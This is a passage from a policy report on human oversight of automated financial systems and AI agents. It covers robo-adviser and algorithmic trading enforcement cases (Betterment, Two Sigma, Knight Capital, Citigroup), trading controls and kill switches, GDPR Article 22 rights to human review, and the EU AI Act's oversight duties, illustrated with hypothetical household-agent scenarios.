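A reviewer of the Australian kind would have had a much better chance of catching the problems. According to Norris McLaughlin's *Better Meant Than Delivered*, clients had enrolled over 275,000 accounts by January 2023, so the problems affected very roughly one in eleven. A random sample of 50 accounts would almost certainly have included at least one affected account. But the trades alone would have looked normal, so the reviewer would have had to work out which losses the software should have harvested and compare them with its actual trades.

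Anyone could have caught the change in scanning quickly, without sampling, by comparing the engineers' change log with the marketing copy. FA Magazine's *Betterment Agrees To Pay $9M To Settle SEC Charges* (2023) reported that the software scanned every other day from January 2016, while some of the company's materials promised daily scans until April 2019. Betterment needed someone whose job included reading both, and the SEC found that the company's written compliance policies were inadequate.

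An earlier case involved a mistake that was easier to see. Wealthfront, a rival robo-adviser, told clients it would watch for wash sales, in which an investor sells a security at a loss and buys back much the same one so soon that tax law disallows the loss. The SEC found wash sales in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting strategy. Because these trades took place, even a small sample would have included some.

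### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that trades for funds and other large clients on the forecasts of computer models. According to the SEC (2025), its employees knew by March 2019 that some of these models were vulnerable, and the firm did not reasonably address the problem. On 16 January 2025 the SEC announced that Two Sigma would pay $90 million in civil penalties, in a settlement that also covered a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers. The firm had already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money.

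Too many people at Two Sigma could change its models' settings. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that employees warned senior management about this access and that the firm delayed effective safeguards. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, an employee accidentally overwrote the settings of several models in June 2022. The firm reversed the changes before the market opened, then limited direct access to certain engineers and required everyone else to request changes in writing.

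From November 2021 to August 2023, one modeller altered the parameters that controlled how far 14 live models had to differ from the firm's other models. In a separate complaint against him, the SEC alleged that he presented the models' forecasts as unique when they in effect copied forecasts the firm already had. As a result of his changes, some clients lost about $165 million, and others gained more than $400 million that they should not have expected.

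Some of his changes went through the new request process, but the SEC found that he knew the requests "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". Two Sigma's prior approval of model changes was therefore nominal.

A human watching the trades would have seen little sign of the problem, because each trade followed from a working model and many made money. The evidence was in the model's settings. A second modeller could have asked why a parameter had changed, rerun the model with the old value and compared its forecasts with those of other models. She would have needed the skill to understand the answer and the authority to refuse the change. Even without her, the firm could have restricted who could edit the settings, which required no judgement about models. It had more than two and a half years to do this between recognising the weakness and the original modeller's first change.

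### One person for 100,000 accounts

Suppose a robo-adviser has 100,000 accounts and one qualified employee who works 1,700 hours a year. She has about one minute a year for each account. That number of accounts is realistic, since Betterment reported nearly 800,000 customers when it settled.

The table assumes that it takes 10 minutes to read a new client's answers, 5 minutes to review a change, 20 minutes to review a sampled file and 2 minutes to check a language model's answer. It also assumes that one client in five makes a change each year, and that each account produces one discretionary order or one language model answer a month.

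| Rule | What she has to do | Work for 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, new clients | Judge each client's answers and portfolio | About 16,700 hours, or ten people for a year |
| Canada, existing clients | Review every change in circumstances | About 1,700 hours a year, her whole job |
| Australia and the EU | Review a sample, say 300 files | 100 hours |
| FINRA Rule 3260 | Approve each discretionary order in writing | 1.2 million approvals, five seconds each |
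| Hong Kong, language models | Check each answer before the client gets it | 40,000 hours, or about 24 people |

The SEC's 2017 guidance has no row because it sets no task for each account.

Relying on one representative would not work in Canada. The CSA's staff say that a firm must have enough representatives as its clients grow. They set no ratio, but even if the firm took ten years to reach 100,000 clients, new clients alone would take up the representative's whole year. The arrangement could formally comply with FINRA Rule 3260 if she signed lists of orders she had no time to read, but regulators would have good reason to call that oversight nominal.

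The Australian approach is the only one here that one person could manage, and how well it works depends on how common the error is. If the algorithm gives bad advice to 1 percent of clients, a random sample of 300 files has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it gives bad advice to one client in a thousand, which is still 100 people, the chance falls to 26 percent. To get back to 95 percent, she would need to review about 3,000 files, which would take 1,000 hours. These figures assume that she recognises every bad file she reviews.

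She could improve the odds by having software flag unusual accounts, such as one with large losses and no harvesting, and reviewing those first. She would also need the power to suspend the algorithm without asking the people who sell it. ASIC allows the same person to understand the algorithm and review its advice, but Two Sigma's experience is a reason to separate the roles, which takes at least two people. Her oversight also doesn't protect the firm from the cost of an error that affects many clients. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim, which could leave most of the losses above the policy's limit.

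Sampling is designed to find errors that many clients share, and it does little about a mistake that concerns only Ruth. Suppose she loses her job in March, but her portfolio is still based on her having a salary and fifteen years before she needs the money. The algorithm is working correctly, and a reviewer who compared the portfolio with her answers would find they match. In Canada the firm would prompt her at least once a year to update her details, and a registered person would have to read the change. In Australia the software might well move her to a safer portfolio if she updated her details, but with 300 files in the sample, the chance that a human opens hers is 0.3 percent.

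## Watching trading algorithms and being able to stop them

Reviewing 300 files a year can uncover a flaw in long-term investment advice, but it is too slow to stop a program that sends thousands of orders before the review begins. Securities regulators have dealt with such programs for well over a decade, and their rules specify which checks the software must make, who must watch it, and how quickly somebody must be able to stop it.

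### The EU's rules

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that trade by algorithm to set effective limits on their systems and prevent erroneous orders. The law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading with human intervention still counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter for a purpose other than routing the order or processing the completed trade.

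The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) relies on software for whatever has to happen fast. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls must block it if its price falls outside a set range or its value or volume is unusually large. Another control caps the number of messages the firm can send to an exchange. An execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has repeated and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on.

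Humans set the limits in advance, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. The firm may override a control to send a blocked order only in exceptional cases and for one specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

The regulation also requires real-time monitoring whenever the firm is sending orders, both by the trader in charge of the algorithm and by a risk function that does not report to that trader. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The people who receive the alert have no fixed deadline, but they must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible". Risk and compliance staff must have the knowledge to follow up on alerts and the authority to challenge the traders, which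 comes close to a legal definition of meaningful oversight.

The Financial Stability Board lists the kill switch as one of several forms of oversight, but these firms are legally required to have one. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one without stopping the others. The firm needs a written policy on using the switch, and compliance staff must always be able to reach somebody who has access to it.

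Each year the firm must test and reassess its trading algorithms and the controls on them. The stress tests use twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it. In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms as part of this assessment, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. Neither MiFID II nor the delegated regulation mentions AI explicitly.

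### The United States and India

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give their customers access. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside sensible limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise her own limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

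The American rule is much less detailed about monitoring. It requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of executed trades, but it sets no deadline in seconds and does not mention a kill switch. It is stricter about when a human check can replace an automated one. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff explained that a broker may rely on manual controls only for an order that it handles entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. If any electronic system is involved in the execution, the broker needs automated controls too, even if a person approved the order beforehand.

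The Market Access Rule does not cover futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, proposed Regulation AT in December 2015. It would have required risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It would also have made many trading firms register and hand over their source code without a subpoena. A revised version in 2016 cut the three levels of risk controls to two.

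The CFTC dropped the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. In a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the list of controls would have stayed as it was in 2015 while markets and computers changed. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to manage the risk. In December 2020, the CFTC instead adopted three short principles, which require exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions, put risk controls on all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions. Tarbert's point is fair, but Quintenz's is harder to accept because Knight Capital failed to manage the risk despite having every reason to protect its own money.

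India's rules are the closest to Ruth's situation because they cover retail investors. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, treats the broker as the principal and the algorithm's supplier as its agent in the legal sense, so the broker must handle complaints about the supplier's product. The exchange must approve each algorithm and give it an identifier that marks every order it sends. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms exceed a set number of orders per second. After several delays, the framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

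If users cannot see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever the logic changes. An agent built on a large language model would probably fall into this category, but it is unclear whether each update to the underlying model would count as a change of logic.

| | EU | US stock brokers | India, retail algorithms |
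|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Price, value, volume, messages, repeated executions | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Existing broker limits, plus exchange testing of each algorithm |
| Who watches | The trader and an independent risk function | Surveillance staff, from immediate trade reports | The exchange, and the broker for its own connections |
| Who can stop it | The firm, for all unexecuted orders | No kill switch in the rule | The exchange, for one algorithm at a time |
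| Who answers for it | Senior management approves a yearly report | The chief executive certifies yearly | The broker answers for the supplier |

SEBI defines a kill switch as an emergency function that should halt trading automatically when preset conditions occur. The EU requires firms to have a kill switch but lets them decide when to use it. A bank that promises customers "a kill switch" could mean either kind.

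### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong at the firm, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

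At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 the eighth server started filling its share of the customers' orders and kept trading after it had filled them. Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, because large positions were piling up in an account that normally held odd leftovers. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit in roughly one second.

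Knight's staff were watching a screen that didn't show the limits, raised no alerts, and lagged when volumes were high. They could not tell where the trades were coming from. The firm had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

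Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the open. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

Senior people at Knight were watching the right account at the right time, but they had no automatic limit to contain the losses while they looked for the cause, and no instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies. Making the chief executive accountable did not help much either. In March 2012 he signed the yearly certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this fell short of what the rule required.

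### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A person made the initial mistake at Citigroup's London broker, and several people then had the chance to stop it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large banks and investment firms, investigated. The times below come mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

On a public holiday in the UK, the desk that normally watched the firm's own algorithmic orders handed that job at 8:48 to a desk that usually looked after outside clients. At 8:54 a trader trying to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked only one field, which should have shown the total value. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by minus one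 and displayed minus 58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counted 65 "hard" blocks among them, which nobody on the desk could override. The trader could dismiss the rest, which were "soft", with one click. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the total could not be calculated for lack of market data. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

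An algorithm then began to sell the shares in small slices. Within six seconds it set off 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and the monitoring screen showed that they all came from one trader. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. As share prices fell across Europe, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen for another reason, saw a large and growing bet against European shares, and realised that something was wrong. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, after several attempts. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and it lost $48 million. A separate team monitored for disorderly markets, but its system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

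The automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94 percent. The nearly $25 billion that could still trade was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had such a block in place since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until eleven days after the error.

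Staff had also weakened an existing control, which suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 they raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. Elsewhere in the firm, traders changed one maximum-size limit 985 times in about a year without the approval that firm policy required.

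In May 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The trader was careless, but Citigroup had designed a warning that people could dismiss without reading, and experiments on automation bias suggest that it should have expected such carelessness. According to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the 2026 briefing gives guidance on hard and soft blocks and draws on lessons from the 2022 crash in Nordic shares.

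### What carries over to a household agent

The most useful lesson for Ruth is that a limit should be enforced outside the software it restricts. If her bank caps each bill payment at $200, an agent that makes a mistake cannot send $1,400, just as a broker's customer cannot raise her own threshold. Duplicate checks and the throttle can also be applied to her agent. For example, an agent that has paid three new payees in an hour could lose its access until a person restores it.

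But if the agent logs in with Ruth's password, the bank can stop it only by locking Ruth out too. India's identifiers and the EU's duty to trace each order are meant to prevent that kind of problem.

Price limits work less well for agents that pay bills than for trading algorithms. A broker can reject an order for a share at twice the market price because the market price is public and up to date. Ruth's March electricity bill has no market price to check against, and comparing it with what she paid in earlier months catches a misplaced decimal point but little else. Suppose she has already paid the $140 bill by phone with her credit card, and the agent pays it again from her current account. The payee, amount and date are all normal, and only Ruth knows that the payment is a duplicate.

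Some failures would not produce any payment to block. If a faulty update made an agent provider's software pay 100,000 households' bills a week late, with a $10 late fee each, customers would lose $1 million. Someone watching the daily number of payments could notice the drop, but would need an alert and a duty to act on it, which the recipients of Knight's 97 emails did not have.

Halting a household agent can also do harm. Disconnecting Knight's faulty router was plainly right, but if a provider switches off every household agent on the first of the month, some customers will miss their rent payments. The EU's trading rules address a similar problem by requiring that firms be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. A shutdown procedure for household agents might let payments the customer has already approved go through and send her a list of unpaid bills.

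Knight and Citigroup also lost their own money, and even that risk had not led them to install controls they already used elsewhere. When an agent makes a mistake with Ruth's account, she usually bears the first loss, so the firm has even less reason to act unless the law shifts that loss to the firm.

A household agent is easier to oversee than a trading algorithm in one respect, because its actions are rarely urgent. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Ruth's agent makes perhaps ten payments a month, and most of them could wait until the evening. A bank could hold any payment to a new payee for a few hours, which would give Ruth or the bank's staff time to cancel it.

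## The right to have a human review an automated decision

Holding a payment for a few hours helps only if somebody reviews it in time. Data protection law offers a later remedy to a person who objects to a decision software has made about her. In the EU, this remedy comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

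Suppose Ruth, in Dublin again, wakes up on Monday to find that her bank has closed her current account, and her rent is due on Thursday. Her agent, running in a data centre abroad, had been moving money at four in the morning. The bank's fraud software gave the account a high risk score, and the bank's agent then closed it.

### Article 22 phrase by phrase

Article 22 gives Ruth the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a human took a real part. Nobody at the bank looked at Ruth's account before it closed, so the closure was based solely on automated processing.

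A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or contracts, such as the end of a contract when an account is closed. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these, a decision qualifies if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or exclude them from something. Refusing a €60 refund would rarely meet any of these criteria.

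The authorities read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not Ruth invokes it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in 2023. The word "right" is misleading here because it suggests that she has to act first. Unless an exception applies, the bank breaks the law as soon as its software closes the account. To comply, the bank would need prior approval from its own staff, meaning that an employee makes the decision before the software acts.

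A firm may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a firm cannot rely on the contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Ruth's bank could argue that only software can stop a suspicious payment within seconds. That argument would be harder to make for closing an account, which can usually wait until an employee has read the file.

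If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let Ruth obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", give her side and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how personal data is used, here the bank, so intervention by a friend or consumer adviser would not count. If the bank relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include a human reviewer.

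The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation fills part of this gap. From July 2027, banks that use automated systems for their customer checks will need meaningful human intervention in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship. Customers will also be able to ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights will not cover a bank's reports of suspicious activity to the authorities.

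The GDPR gives firms one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex, which may be longer than Ruth's landlord will wait.

### When a human's involvement counts

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's result without influencing it, because under the guidelines that decision still counts as automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and has to consider all the relevant data, including anything the complainant has added if the review follows a complaint. The guidelines set no minimum time, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether, for example, a well-trained bank employee who had forty seconds to read the whole file had assessed it thoroughly.

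Several Uber drivers tested this right in court after the company's software flagged them for fraud and they lost their accounts. Uber answered that its risk staff examined such cases and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost an account permanently. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not been able to put their case to those employees.

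The appeal court expected the firm to prove what its reviewers had actually done, so two signatures alone would not be enough. Ruth's bank would need to record who looked at her account, what that person saw and whether they could have kept it open.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement, and that drivers received too little information about this. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority also objected to temporary deactivations, and that it required human review to be effective and able to change the outcome. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight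 On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed and has already changed its practices.

How often reviewers overturn the software is a separate matter, and none of these tests sets a minimum rate.

### Scores and explanations

The company that produces a score is often not the one that acts on it. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it starts, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant would have no useful remedy, since the lender cannot explain the score and the bureau would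 not have to.

Suppose Ruth's bank buys its risk scores from a fraud-detection company and closes nearly every account that scores above 90. The score itself then probably counts as a decision, which brings the fraud-detection company under Article 22 as well as the bank. The company has no contract with Ruth, so it can't use the contract exception and would need another, most likely a law that authorises this kind of fraud scoring. If the bank's staff really weigh each score against other evidence, the score is only an input to the bank's decision.

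Ruth also needs to know what she is contesting. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the Court of Justice explained that phrase in a February 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might.

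Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to give an explanation simply on the ground that its method was a trade secret. The court required a firm claiming trade secrecy to disclose the secret to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

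For Ruth, a useful explanation might be that three transfers from a foreign data centre raised her score from 40 to 93, and that the same transfers from her phone would have raised it only to 45. She could reply that her agent made the transfers from the data centre, and a reviewer could check this. If the bank's software is built on a large language model, this kind of explanation is harder to produce, because the reasons the model gives may not match what caused the result.

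### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right with a list of conditions under which a firm may automate a decision. The larger change would let a firm use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

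At present the bank would have trouble showing that it needed software to close Ruth's account, so an employee has to decide first. Under the proposal, the bank could close the account automatically and involve a person only if she asked. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) warned more generally that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

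The Council has gone back and forth on the Commission's change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop it. A June draft from the Council of the European Union again amended the article, restoring the language of a right and keeping the right to human intervention. But the preamble in the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), allowed a firm to automate a decision that a human could also have taken. If that passage survives, governments will have restored the old wording but kept most of the Commission's change.

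The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, and that talks cannot start until it does. Two parliamentary committees published a draft report in June that largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

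### Britain, California, Brazil and China

The UK has already loosened its rule. It kept its own copy of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that copy with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A firm may now leave most significant decisions to software without meeting one of the three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply, in modified form, to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

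The UK text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. These regulations could make the test clearer for firms, or they could make it easy to meet.

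The 2025 Act created a short list of purposes, including crime prevention, for which a firm may use personal data without weighing its interests against the person's. A firm that relies on this list may not take a significant decision by software alone. A British bank that closes suspicious accounts automatically must therefore justify its use of the data on another basis, such as its ordinary legitimate interests.

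California's privacy regulator has written the most exact test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give consumers notice beforehand. They must also let consumers opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

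California's list of significant decisions includes providing or denying checking accounts and transmitting funds, so it appears to include Ruth's case. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which is most of what a bank holds about its customers. The rule is more likely to help someone whose landlord or employer uses such software.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people ask for a human to review a decision made solely by automated processing. Before the law took effect, a provisional measure removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. Congress restored it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially startups', and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand, so Brazilians still have a right to a review, but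 a company can have software carry it out.

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on her rights and interests, and can refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. She can sue if the firm rejects her request. The law contains no provision for a human reviewer, but a firm that wants to go ahead after a refusal would presumably need a human to make a new decision.

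### A closed account, a refused refund and a blocked payment

| | The bank's agent closes Ruth's account | It refuses her €60 refund | It blocks a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Human decides first, unless an exception applies | Probably too minor | Only if the consequences are serious |
| UK | Human on request | Probably too minor | Only if the consequences are serious |
| California | On the list, but bank data is mostly exempt | Not on the list | On the list, but bank data is mostly exempt |
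| Brazil | Review on request, possibly by software | The same, if it affects her interests | The same, if it affects her interests |
| China | She can refuse a decision made only by software | Probably too minor | Only if the influence is major |

Small refunds are the weak point in most of these systems, and handling them is one of the jobs companies are quickest to give to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) lists typical agents with the EU rules each one triggers. It attaches Article 22 of the GDPR to agents that screen job applicants, but lists the GDPR only in general terms for agents that process refunds or pay invoices. A firm could reject 100,000 claims of €60 each and keep €6 million without making any one decision that is clearly significant.

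The effects of blocked payments vary more. Stopping a €140 electricity payment that Ruth confirms an hour later has a trivial effect. But if the bank blocks the €40,000 deposit on a house on the day it is due, she could lose the house, and the decision looks as significant as a refused loan. The bank's software may not be able to distinguish between the two. The Uber case suggests that a temporary measure can qualify if it cuts off someone's income, so a freeze on an account that receives wages is probably covered too.

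### Harm from someone else's agent

In a hypothetical case, Tom is a personal trainer who owns the gym that Ruth left. Her agent disputes his last €60 charge with her card issuer, and the issuer's software reverses it. Other former members' agents do the same. After the tenth dispute, his payment processor automatically closes his merchant account. He loses most of his income, though he never agreed to deal with any of this software.

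Tom's best claim is against the payment company, which ended his contract without human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR protects him because he trades as an individual. If he had set up a limited company, it would have no such right, since the GDPR protects only people. The payment company would also have to explain that the disputes counted against him. Its reviewer could read the disputes, but might find only the agents' accusations.

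Tom has almost no claim against Ruth, because the GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, and managing her own bills is a clear example. The GDPR does apply to companies that provide the means for such activity, so the agent provider has duties when it handles Tom's data. It is much less certain whether the provider has made a decision about Tom.

His lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the card issuer drew strongly on what Ruth's agent told it. The argument seems weak, because the ruling concerned a score that predicted a person's behaviour, while the agent made a claim about one charge. It would be stronger if the provider rated merchants for honesty and its agents used the ratings to choose which merchants' charges to dispute.

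The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has started to look at this problem. Malcolm (2026), an executive director there, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that agents may gain access to third parties' information, for example by going through a user's contacts to send invitations. Malcolm acknowledges that such agents raise new questions about how the law applies, and expects to publish guidance in spring 2027.

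### Decisions the account holder delegated

Suppose Ruth's own agent pays the fraudulent €1,400 invoice, and she asks the agent provider for a human review. She may have no right to one. Article 22 protects people from being subject to decisions, and the usual cases involve an organisation with power over someone, such as a lender or an employer. Ruth chose the agent, told it to pay her bills and could have switched it off, so the provider can argue that the decision was hers and that its software only carried it out.

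That argument is good if she named the payee and the amount. It is weaker if the agent, not Ruth, judged that the invoice was genuine. The provider also chose the model and decided which warning signs would make it stop. But even if a court treated the payment as the provider's decision, the provider could probably rely on the contract exception, because Ruth bought a service that pays bills without asking. She would then be entitled to have a human at the provider reconsider the decision, provided that losing €1,400 counts as a significant effect, which it would for many households but not all.

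If Ruth tapped "Approve" before the payment left, the provider can argue that the decision was not solely automated because a human took part. The UK definition does not specify whether that human must work for the controller. The guidelines were written with the controller's staff in mind, but a court could well decide that an account holder who saw the payee, the amount and the new bank details had made the decision herself. If her screen showed only "Bill ready. Approve?", she lacked the relevant data, and her tap should count for no more than the signatures of Uber's two employees.

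Ruth did not delegate the bank's decisions, so if the bank refuses her agent's payments or closes her account because of them, she has the same rights as any other customer. Against the agent's provider, she may do better with contract or consumer law than with a request for human review. A reviewer there could find out why the agent trusted the invoice and stop it from paying the next one, but could not order the fraudster's bank to return the €1,400.

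## Oversight built into high-risk systems

A person reviewing an agent's mistake can do little if the software kept no usable record or nobody can tell why it acted. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem at the design stage. Lawmakers borrowed the approach from product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to fit a guard to a saw before selling it. The Act's human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and few agents that handle household money qualify.

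The Act splits responsibility between a "provider", which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that writes its own software is both provider and deployer.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose Ruth, in Dublin, asks her bank for a €6,000 loan for a new boiler. The bank's software gives her a low score, and Aoife, a loan officer, oversees that software. Article 14 requires the software's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the tools for this into the software, tell the bank what to set up, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that the system must give the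 overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4): the overseer can | What this could mean for Aoife |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows it has seen few applicants with foreign payslips, and notices that refusals have doubled since Tuesday |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Her screen reminds her how often low scores have been wrong |
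| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 540 is a good score, and what it predicts |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve Ruth's loan despite the score |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt the scoring, and applications then wait for staff instead of failing |

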